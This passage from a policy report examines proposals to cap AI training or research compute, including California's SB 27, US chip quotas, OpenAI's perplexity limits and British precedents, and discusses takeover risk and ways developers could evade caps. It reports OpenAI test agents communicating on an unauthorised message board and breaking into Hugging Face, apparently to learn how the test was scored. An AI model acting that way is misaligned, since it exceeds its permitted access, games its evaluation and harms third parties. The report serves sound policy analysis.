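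The revenue test spares small businesses the heavier duties, but it would also spare a start-up with billions from investors and few customers. A cap meant to prevent a dangerous model could not sensibly include such an exemption. If Sam McCandlish is right that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, those models would fall below SB 53's compute threshold and would not need a release report.

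The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 33,000 H100s, and at $2 per chip-hour the run would cost around $140 million. A fine of less than 1% of that would hardly deter a company already spending so much to train a model. The penalty may be enough to make a company file a report, especially one that cares about its reputation, but enforcing a cap would require a much larger penalty or the power to turn off the chips.

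New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025 than when it was signed. The earlier version prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered distilled models if the compute used to make them cost more than $5 million, and exempted universities' academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban on risky releases and made the act similar to SB 53.

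The amended Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet been enforced.

The abandoned draft of New York's law is probably more useful for designing a British cap than the version the state enacted. A British law that copied its distillation clause would cover a company that trained a huge model in Texas and distilled it in London, and copying its exemption for universities would address one of the main objections to a low cap. The draft's history is less encouraging for supporters of a cap, because its ban on risky releases was dropped in negotiations even though it would not have restricted training.

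Some American legislators now want to regulate AI models at an earlier stage. Huxiu reports that an Illinois act on AI safety measures makes development a trigger for regulation, although the main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin at deployment. SB 27, California's new bill on research compute, would go further than any of these laws.

### The revoked American order

The 10^26 figure in these state laws came from President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required companies to report to the Department of Commerce if they were training or planning to train a model above that level. They also had to describe how they protected the model and give the results of safety tests.

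The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because of concern about engineered diseases. A British cap could likewise set a low limit for one dangerous field and a higher one for everything else. The order also required reports on any data centre with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s, whether or not its owner reported training a large model there. An inspector with reports on both models and data centres could compare what a company said it had trained with what its machines could do.

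In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never completed it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant for wartime industry, because Congress had not passed a law on AI. A British cap set by an Act of Parliament would be harder to remove than an executive order. But if the Act let a minister set the FLOP figure, a new government could raise it so high that the cap affected no one.

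### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful systems to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. A government decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Britain could likewise pass an Act and set the threshold in later regulations. When the Korean law took effect, officials said no model yet met its conditions, although outside estimates put Grok 3 and Grok 4 above 10^26 FLOP. This may be because the decree has other conditions, or because developers disclose so little. The lack of disclosure would also be a problem for a cap if a company denied exceeding the limit.

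China does not appear to limit training compute by law, nor does any other country. China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, cover services offered to the public. Some providers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch, while research that the public cannot use is exempt. China therefore controls releases, but not on the basis of training compute. In practice, American restrictions on the chips Chinese developers can buy limit their compute.

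### The chip quotas of 2025

The Biden administration tried to extend that kind of control to most of the world. The AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including the UK, could buy advanced chips without a national quota. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Each other country, including India, Israel and Poland, had a quota equivalent to about 50,000 H100s in total from 2025 to 2027.

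Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count towards the quota. A government that accepted American security conditions could double its country's allowance, and approved companies could build large data centres outside the quota. An approved company based in Britain could have built in most of the world if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in the first group of countries and no more than 7% in any single country in the second. American companies also had to keep half of their AI computing power in the United States. This was the only part of the system that might have held back construction in Britain.

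The American rule measured chips by multiplying their speed by the number of bits in each operation, so an 8-bit operation counted half as much as a 16-bit one. Under the EU's method, a developer that switches the same chips from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can double its recorded compute in the same time. The American method would give both runs roughly the same total, so it may be better for a cap meant to track how much the machines are used.

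The quotas limited the size of a country's chip stock, not how the chips were used. A government could still train one model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days by running 50,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed. The same quota could have held back a country that wanted chips only to run hospital software. A separate part of the rule did use training compute. It required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but companies could still train them.

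Trump's Department of Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. The Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Nvidia had campaigned against the rule to protect its sales, and the European Commission had objected that it divided EU members into two groups. The withdrawal shows how strongly sellers and excluded countries will resist a limit on chips. The quotas had no time to affect the training of dangerous models, so there is little evidence of whether they would have slowed it.

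Britain could be subject to a rule like this one even though it could not issue one itself. The US government could have moved the UK into the group of countries with quotas by amending its own regulations, without a vote in the British Parliament.

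## Foreign proposals to limit compute directly

In December 2026 a Californian senator proposed limiting how much of its computing power a company may use to build better AI. No country yet has such a limit in law. A draft bill in Congress would let a federal regulator impose a similar limit. Neither proposal gives a figure, but both would apply to the American developers that a British cap could not easily cover.

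### What SB 27 would require

California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsors it along with the campaign groups Encode and the Secure AI Project. The bill is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Becker said it would establish "a mechanism to pace AI development when capabilities outpace safety", according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*.

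The bill would cover any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay. Becker said this meant the five fastest-moving laboratories, but Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that he did not name them. Unlike the revenue test in SB 53, a spending test would also cover a well-funded start-up with few customers.

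Lifland and colleagues describe two limits that these developers would face from 1 April 2027. The first would cap the percentage of their compute that goes to frontier research, including training runs, experiments and the AI agents that help with the work. The second would make a developer wait before using a new model to speed up its own research. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

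Suppose the wait were three months and a developer finished a model on 1 June. From the next day, it could sell the model, test it, train it further or use it for security. But it could not use the model to help design a successor until September, and if it changed the model's weights in August, the three months would start again.

The California Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with disasters, would review both limits every quarter. From July 2027 it could also slow AI progress in other ways or make developers spend a minimum share of their compute on safety. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks these powers might extend to an absolute limit on what models can do.

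Developers would publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities, how they divide their compute, and how much their staff think AI speeds up their work. Independent evaluators would not start checking the reports until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Until then the state would have no power to audit the figures itself.

The attorney general could ask a court to order a developer to comply and to fine it up to $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for each day of each violation. The percentage is also blank, but if legislators chose 1%, a company with revenue of $50 billion would risk a fine of $500 million a day. If the maximum were only $1 million a day, breaking the cap for a year would cost up to $365 million, which some of these companies could treat as a business expense.

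The April start date looks optimistic, because a Californian law normally takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes. An April start would require two-thirds of each house to approve the bill as an urgent measure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, both support new AI rules, though they might not sign this bill.

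### How much a percentage cap would slow research

Take a developer that uses 60% of its compute for research, and suppose California caps the share at 40%. The developer loses a third of its research compute at once. If its total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the time until its research compute is back at the old level is:

ln(0.60 / 0.40) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.44 years, or just over five months

After a year, the developer would have about 67% more research compute than just before the cap began, but only two-thirds of what it would have had without a cap. Its research compute would therefore stay about five months behind for as long as the cap and the growth rate stayed the same. A lower cap would cause a longer delay.

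| Cap on research share | Research compute on the first day, compared with before | Time to return to the old level |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 5 months |
| 30% | 50% | 9 months |
| 20% | 33% | 14 months |
| 15% | 25% | 18 months |

To stop research compute from growing at all, the emergency office would have to lower the cap by about a fifth every quarter. A cap that started at 40% would fall to 16% after a year. The quarterly reviews are therefore at least as important as the percentage that legislators first choose.

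The cap would allow models of any size, but large ones could take longer to train. Under a 40% cap, a developer with 500,000 H100s could use 200,000 of them for research. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would take about 21 weeks to complete a single training run of 10^27 FLOP. The 300,000 chips available for research before the cap would have taken about 14 weeks. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP per run would forbid that model but let the developer use all its chips for smaller experiments.

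A cap on the share of compute used to make models more capable would leave the rest available for other work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company cuts that share from 64% to 19%. The share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and safety research's from 4% to 11%. Such a cap would therefore be much less threatening to data-centre investors than a limit on chips, provided there were enough customers to keep the machines in use.

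Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement, by about a year. The formula above gives 19 months for a fall from 64% to 15%. Their shorter estimate would fit a developer whose compute grew just over fourfold a year, and research can also speed up for reasons other than compute. They think even a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

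### How developers could avoid the limits

The AI Futures Project, where Lifland and his co-authors work, advised one of the bill's sponsors and wants the bill to pass, but it lists several ways developers could get round the bill.

The project's main concern is that both limits apply only to research with models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP. As methods improve, a new model just below that figure might be better than the older, larger models that the waiting period allows. At Anson Ho's central estimate of a tenfold improvement a year, a new model of just under 10^25 FLOP would match one of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP from six months earlier. At the top of his range, it would match one of 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Sam McCandlish's figure for Claude suggests that some leading models are small enough to be matched in this way. These figures justify the project's recommendation to remove or revise the exemption.

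The exemption might also let companies avoid the bill entirely. A company counts as a very large frontier developer only if it spends $1 billion on research with models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company that moved enough of its work to smaller models would no longer be covered.

The bill would also let developers reduce their reported share of research without doing less of it, because it counts operations and each developer could choose how to measure them. If a company spent half its chip time on research using 16-bit numbers and half on serving customers using 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed, research would account for only a third of its operations. The company would then meet a 40% cap without reassigning any chips. The AI Futures Project adds that developers with a wider mix of chips would have more opportunity to do this.

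Start-ups are another gap, because they could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and their work would not count towards the developer's cap. If the developer then got the results, the start-ups would in effect have continued its research outside the cap.

All of these problems would be easier to handle if someone could check companies' records of their compute use from the beginning. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a waiting period depends on such checks, since a developer could break the rule on computers that nobody monitors. In a longer version of the reallocation proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have companies log the chip-hours behind each piece of work, along with details such as chip type, model and user. They accept that companies could cheat this basic system,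 but think that extra safeguards could let auditors keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to deceive them. California would enforce its cap for a year and a half without any such check.

There is some disagreement about which of the two limits matters more. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a compute cap to be as good as a waiting period or slightly better, though they call the comparison rougher than usual. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period does more once AI agents do most of the research. They would combine the two, as SB 27 does.

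### Supporters and opponents

Becker argues that competition between companies is overwhelming their safety checks. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, said developers largely skip basic safety practices because none is willing to fall behind. This supports a law more strongly than it supports voluntary promises, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, while a cap on all five would slow them together.

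Some people inside the companies agree. Mowshowitz lists two OpenAI employees, Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao, among those who welcomed the bill, and reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hoped Google would support it. All three were speaking for themselves. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, liked other parts of the bill but worried about using a fraction of compute as the measure.

That worry is partly justified, because a percentage cap affects companies very differently. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people may already use less than 40% of its compute for research, while one with few customers might use 80% and have to halve that share. A few weeks before the bill appeared, Leicht (2026) warned in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody had worked out what "pacing" AI would mean in practice, and that politicians might hastily adopt a flawed version. He also thinks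 governments will probably try to slow AI down before long, so he wants better-designed measures rather than none.

The usual objection to any American limit is that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American companies cut research to 40% of their compute while Chinese companies kept it at 60%, the American companies together would still have six times as much research compute.

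However, that advantage depends on adding the American companies' research compute together. If five equal companies shared the American total, each would have only about 20% more than a Chinese project that pooled everything in the country. Parrack discusses this possibility, along with the risk that export controls fail. If neither happens, the United States could probably keep its lead under a moderate cap, but by a smaller margin than nine to one.

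David Sacks's complaint that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is too low matters less here, because the $1 billion spending test would protect small companies even if their models exceeded that threshold.

### Other bills, in California and Congress

SB 11, one of more than a dozen AI bills that California legislators introduced on the same day, would impose an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz. It is probably the bill that KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Such a moratorium would be stricter than a cap on research compute, because a developer could not comply by moving some of its chips to other work.

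Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 may have better prospects, because the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and it builds on SB 53. It would place state-assigned evaluators with large developers and let the emergency office suspend a model's training, use or release. It does not ration compute, but an order to suspend training would stop a dangerous run completely, whereas a developer under SB 27 could continue the run on a smaller share of its chips.

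*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with supporters from both parties, would directly address the speed of development. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of AISI, to require companies to stay within bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of those inputs, so the centre could in effect cap research compute or set a ceiling on training runs. It could also limit how fast models' capabilities grow.

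A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty similar to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill is the closest American equivalent of Alex Sobel's bill in Britain.

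| Proposal | Would it limit compute? | Other main power |
|---|---|---|
| SB 27 (California) | Yes, the share used for research | Waiting period before internal use |
| AB 1 (California) | No | Suspending training, use or release |
| SB 11 (California) | By stopping the work, not rationing it | Moratorium |
| SAFE AI Act (federal) | Yes, if the regulator chose to | Blocking a model's release |
| MONITOR Act (federal) | No | Licence needed before release |
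| FRONTIER Act (federal) | No | Blocking dangerous models |
| Sanders-Casar bill (federal) | By banning superintelligence | Prison terms |

The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the Act would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, developers might not face a limit on compute until 2029.

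### Whether federal law would override California's

Congress can override state law, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set aside state laws on AI model development for three years. Newsweek notes that the draft, as written, could conflict with California's proposals. A research-compute cap is almost certainly a rule about development, so SB 27 could lose force soon after taking effect.

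Opinion in Congress seems to have moved the other way, though. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three newer bills, including Trahan's own FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. They call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to pass something like SB 27.

Companies could also challenge the bill in court by arguing that California may not control computing in other states. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even if the farms were elsewhere. But that law applied only to what companies sold in California, and SB 27 would go further by regulating what they did inside a data centre in Texas or Tennessee.

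### Dario Amodei's plan

The idea behind the bills came from the AI industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Two months later, he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* based on five principles: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside the laboratories, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and government control over the pace of the frontier.

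Amodei suggests that a developer should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block training it considered too risky. That would resemble a cap with permits more than a fixed ceiling, because officials would judge each case. He rejects a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI and that companies can build it safely if they go slowly enough.

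Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is making AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Legislators therefore have good reason to be careful about who writes the rules, but not to reject the rules themselves, and a waiting period with an independent inspector would bind Anthropic too.

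Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, has proposed a different kind of delay, under which companies could not use a model for their own AI research until they had released it to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears that this would give a company impatient to use a model for its own research a reason to release it before it was safe. SB 27 avoids this problem because releasing a model early does not shorten the wait.

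### OpenAI's perplexity limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting the results of training rather than inputs such as compute. In an essay of 22 November, he suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. They would promise not to pass each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models' behaviour.

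To measure perplexity, a tester shows the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it gives to each correct next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss:

loss = −average of ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

A small fall in a model's loss can mean a large gain in ability. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at around 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if choosing between two equally likely options.

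A loss limit has an advantage over a FLOP cap because it doesn't become looser as training methods improve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who made a similar point, calling perplexity much better than compute alone because efficiency gains appear to drive so much of the progress. A developer can also check the loss during training and stop when it reaches the limit.

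Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He objected that loss ignores reinforcement learning and is easy to manipulate. He also noted that the two companies' figures are not comparable, because each tests its models on its own code. Repetitive code is easier to predict, so the same model could have a loss of 0.80 at one company and 0.95 at another. A limit of 0.85 would then stop the first company but not the second.

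An outside body could solve that problem by keeping a secret collection of text and testing every company's models on it. It would also have to measure loss per character, since companies divide text into tokens in different ways. AISI could do this if developers gave it their models straight after the main training run. But a common test would not address the more serious criticism, Kaplan's warning that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning.

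OpenAI's plan also lacks an enforcer. The Rupture Brief notes that neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's leaders, includes outside checks. Kaplan's reply does, by placing evaluators inside the laboratories. Without outside checks, each company would assess itself when it had the most to gain from a lenient assessment.

### What an American limit would change for Britain

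If SB 27 or a strong version of the SAFE AI Act passed, British ministers considering a limit would no longer be doing so alone. The difference would be clearest for Google DeepMind, because a British cap could cover its London researchers but not the American data centres they use, while a Californian cap would apply to its parent company, Google. If the law counted all of Google's compute, the company could not avoid the cap by moving a training run to another country.

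An American limit on the share of chips a developer uses for research would also weaken the argument that Britain would lose access to the best models if it imposed its own rule. A developer could meet such a limit by moving some of its chips to other work, whereas it cannot make a finished model comply with a lower FLOP ceiling. Britain could require any large developer that sells there to prove it was meeting the American limit. Companies already obeying the law at home would have little reason to leave the British market.

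The US government could hardly call a British limit discriminatory if it copied a federal one. But if Britain copied a Californian limit that the Trump administration opposed, ministers would be taking sides between California and the federal government while still trying to settle their own dispute with Washington over the digital services tax. A federal law would also help more in the G20 talks, because California cannot negotiate with China on behalf of the United States.

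American legislation might make a British cap easier to pass but less necessary. If California slowed the five leading developers, Britain would get much of the benefit without its own law. The monthly reports would be public, so British officials could see how those companies divided their compute without the power to demand the figures. Ministers who dislike the idea of a cap could reasonably say that California was already dealing with the problem.

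The UK would have one good reason to legislate anyway. Under SB 27 as introduced, a start-up in London with no limit on its compute could use a Californian developer's newest model for AI research during the waiting period and sell the results back. Stricter enforcement of California's cap would make that work more valuable. If British start-ups began doing this on a large scale, a British rule might be the only way to stop them, and it would then have domestic activity to restrict.

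## Past incidents and the conditions that could lead to a cap

Several alarming AI events in 2026 required a response from British ministers, but none led to a limit on training compute. Ministers tightened policy after some of them. It is hard to say how much the events caused this, because Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July, partway through the series.

### Four events in 2026

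In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended computer network that AISI had built to test hacking skills. British policy did not change, and that month Kanishka Narayan was still defending the approach of regulating AI at the point of use.

In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber security skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's scoring worked.

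British policy changed more in the following months than after any other event of the year. By early August, Narayan was saying that the government might make testing compulsory. On 13 October, the Commons business committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). About a week later, the government proposed its clause on AI companies.

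The break-in probably contributed to this, but the change of prime minister may have too. Narayan served under both leaders. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that he gave evidence as a minister on 8 July, twelve days before Burnham took office. He sounded more open to regulation in August than in April, but either the break-in or the change of prime minister could explain that.

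In the third event, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and most working-age benefits, took its online services down on 26 November after a cyberattack. Payments continued, and the department found no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. Four days later Burnham told senior MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer he said the government was "confirming" an AI-enabled attack, according to the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

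Downing Street said only that the evidence "suggested" the cyberattack was AI-enabled. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. Ministers have not named an attacker.

Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also lists two larger measures: £500 million for testing frontier models and strengthening cyber defences, and a national cyber plan due on 9 December. Neither was a response to the attack, since the money came from the October Budget and, Martin reports, officials had already delayed the plan several times.

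Burnham had other reasons for his broader warning to the MPs that AI had reached a "tipping point". He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he had just received the letter from AISI's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to Constantin's *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (2026), the letter cited Anthropic's report that its models had led 26% of the company's research work in August, with a human watching. The letter also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

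On 1 December AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, a practice network, without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The test was easier than a real attack because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, no model had beaten AISI's easy network until April.

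Five days after that report, Jonathan Reynolds said Britain could not remove the risks of AI by passing a law, according to Corbett. AISI had tested the models through voluntary cooperation, so a minister could even cite its findings as evidence that the present system works.

Training compute was not clearly the problem in any of the four events. The obvious remedies for a hacked department are better defences and faster repairs. The National Cyber Security Centre said that the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing did not exploit new kinds of weakness, and that organisations needed to get the basics right. An escape from a test suggests a need for stronger containment. OpenAI does not appear to have published the training compute of GPT-6.2 Astra, so nobody outside the company can say whether a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have prevented the model from being trained.

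### The conditions ministers have stated

Rishi Sunak's government set out its conditions for legislating on AI in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's response to a public consultation. The government expected every country to need AI legislation eventually, "once understanding of risk has matured", and said Britain would legislate when ministers were confident it was right. Nobody outside government could tell whether either condition had been met, because ministers could always say that understanding had not matured enough.

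The paper was clearer about who would face binding rules, namely the few organisations developing highly capable general-purpose systems. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the same government accepted that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced models.

In 2024 the Commons science committee asked the government to name the criteria that would trigger a decision to legislate, including measures of what models can do and "training requirements such as compute power". The next government would then report to Parliament every quarter on whether AI had met them. High compute use would be a warning sign that a law might be needed, but that law would not have to cap compute. For example, a model trained with 10^27 FLOP might prompt ministers to introduce a testing law without limiting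 the compute used to train later models.

No British government appears to have published such criteria. If ministers had said in advance that they would legislate once a model took over AISI's hardest network, they would have had to act after the December report or explain why they had changed their minds. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps, the first of which is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or of the level of risk at which the government should step in.

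The most recent condition came in August, when Narayan said the government would consider requiring tests before deployment if existing safeguards proved inadequate, according to McCann (2026), in *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*. McCann's account gives no standard for judging whether safeguards are inadequate. The measure is also a poor fit for the incidents that prompted the remark. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a law requiring more tests would not have stopped them unless it also set rules for running tests safely.

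A month later, Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, in a letter that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Read literally, that includes a compute cap, but ministers often use such phrases to avoid ruling anything out. The specific measures they have discussed are tests, incident reports and inspections.

### Two British bans that came quickly

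Parliament can legislate quickly when it wants to. In 2001 ministers believed that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 already let them prevent human cloning. On 15 November the High Court ruled that it did not, because the Act defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. At the time, an Italian doctor, Severino Antinori, was publicly saying he intended to clone a baby. The government introduced a bill within a week, each House passed it in a day, and the Human Reproductive Cloning Act became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling.

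The Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Ministers had promised a ban months earlier, almost nobody in Britain wanted to clone babies, and no industry stood to lose money. The Act also didn't stop scientists from cloning embryos for medical research. Those scientists would otherwise have been its most influential opponents.

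The second case is fracking, which extracts gas by pumping liquid into rock at high pressure and can set off small earthquakes. After tremors near Blackpool in 2011, the government required companies to pause if their pumping caused a tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more. Cuadrilla repeatedly exceeded this limit at a site in Lancashire, and in August 2019 it caused a tremor of magnitude 2.9. The regulator concluded that it could not reliably predict the size of such tremors. On 2 November, a few weeks before a general election, ministers announced a moratorium on fracking in England.

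Ministers needed no new Act to impose the moratorium on fracking, because companies already required a minister's consent to frack and ministers could stop giving it. A later government could reverse the decision just as easily. Liz Truss lifted the moratorium in September 2022, and Rishi Sunak restored it the following month.

| | Cloning, 2001 | Fracking, 2019 | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ministers had to decide | Which act to forbid | Whether to keep giving consent | How many FLOP to allow |
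| Evidence of a breach | A pregnancy | Public earthquake readings | Company records and chip use |
| Legal power | A very short Act | Existing consents | A new Act and a regulator |
| Known British activity | None | One company fracking | No frontier-scale training |
| Effect of acting alone | Stops it in Britain | Stops the local tremors | Training can continue abroad |

A UK training cap shares one advantage with the cloning ban, since it would forbid something nobody is known to be doing in Britain. Otherwise, the cloning Act is closer to Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, because both forbid the outcome people fear, whereas a compute cap forbids an earlier step that may turn out to be harmless.

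Narayan's claim that Britain has in effect already banned superintelligence also resembles the ministers' mistake in 2001. If a court ruled that a company could lawfully train such a system here, he would face the same embarrassment. He could then ask Parliament for a short ban on superintelligence, which would not need a FLOP figure.

The fracking case suggests a more practical route to a cap. Parliament could first require permits for large training runs and let the regulator grant nearly all of them. If a dangerous model later appeared, ministers could stop granting permits within days, much as they did with fracking in 2019. Supporters of a cap may therefore gain more from a mild licensing law than from an ambitious bill that fails. But a new government could start granting the permits again just as quickly.

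### An American limit

If Congress limited the compute American developers could use for training, they would complain that foreign competitors could still train freely, which would give the US government a reason to ask its allies for matching laws. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, it offered some countries more chips if they accepted American security conditions, and it could make Britain a similar offer. British ministers would find it hard to refuse because the country relies so heavily on American chips and models, and Reynolds's fear of losing access would become an argument for a cap.

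Ministers would then introduce a bill copying the American limit, and their Commons majority would probably pass it. A Californian law such as SB 27 would put less pressure on Britain, because a state has no foreign policy and cannot offer Britain chips.

Ministers could also satisfy the US government with a weaker measure. They could require developers selling in Britain to show that they obey the American limit, or stop British start-ups from doing AI research that the limit was meant to delay. Neither measure would burden Britain much, and both would leave its data-centre owners free to rent to anyone else.

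### An agreement through the G20

According to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026), Burnham's negotiations over a "Manchester Compact" lead up to the G20 summit he will host in Manchester in November 2027. The United States hands over the G20 chair at a summit in Miami. Before then, AISI is to publish proposals for international standards. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

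His four principles contain no limit on compute, so Britain or another member would have to propose one. Because the G20 works by consensus, the United States or China could block the proposal. G20 declarations are also not legally binding, so governments would have to negotiate a separate treaty to restrict training, perhaps the convention that the business committee wants. The treaty would need a numerical limit on compute and a system of inspection.

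Even a signed treaty would not by itself change British law. The government must normally put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and Parliament must pass an Act if the treaty creates new crimes or powers. Britain signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 but did not pass the necessary Act until April 1996. It moved faster on landmines, signing a treaty in December 1997 and passing an Act the following July. If leaders signed a compute treaty at Manchester, which would be remarkably quick, a British cap might follow between mid-2028 and early 2031.

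Supporters of a cap who would start with a group of willing countries can also cite the landmines treaty as an encouraging precedent, because Britain joined it even though the United States, Russia and China did not. But Britain could give up its landmines without losing access to anything made by those three countries. A compute treaty without the United States would not cover most of the world's AI computers.

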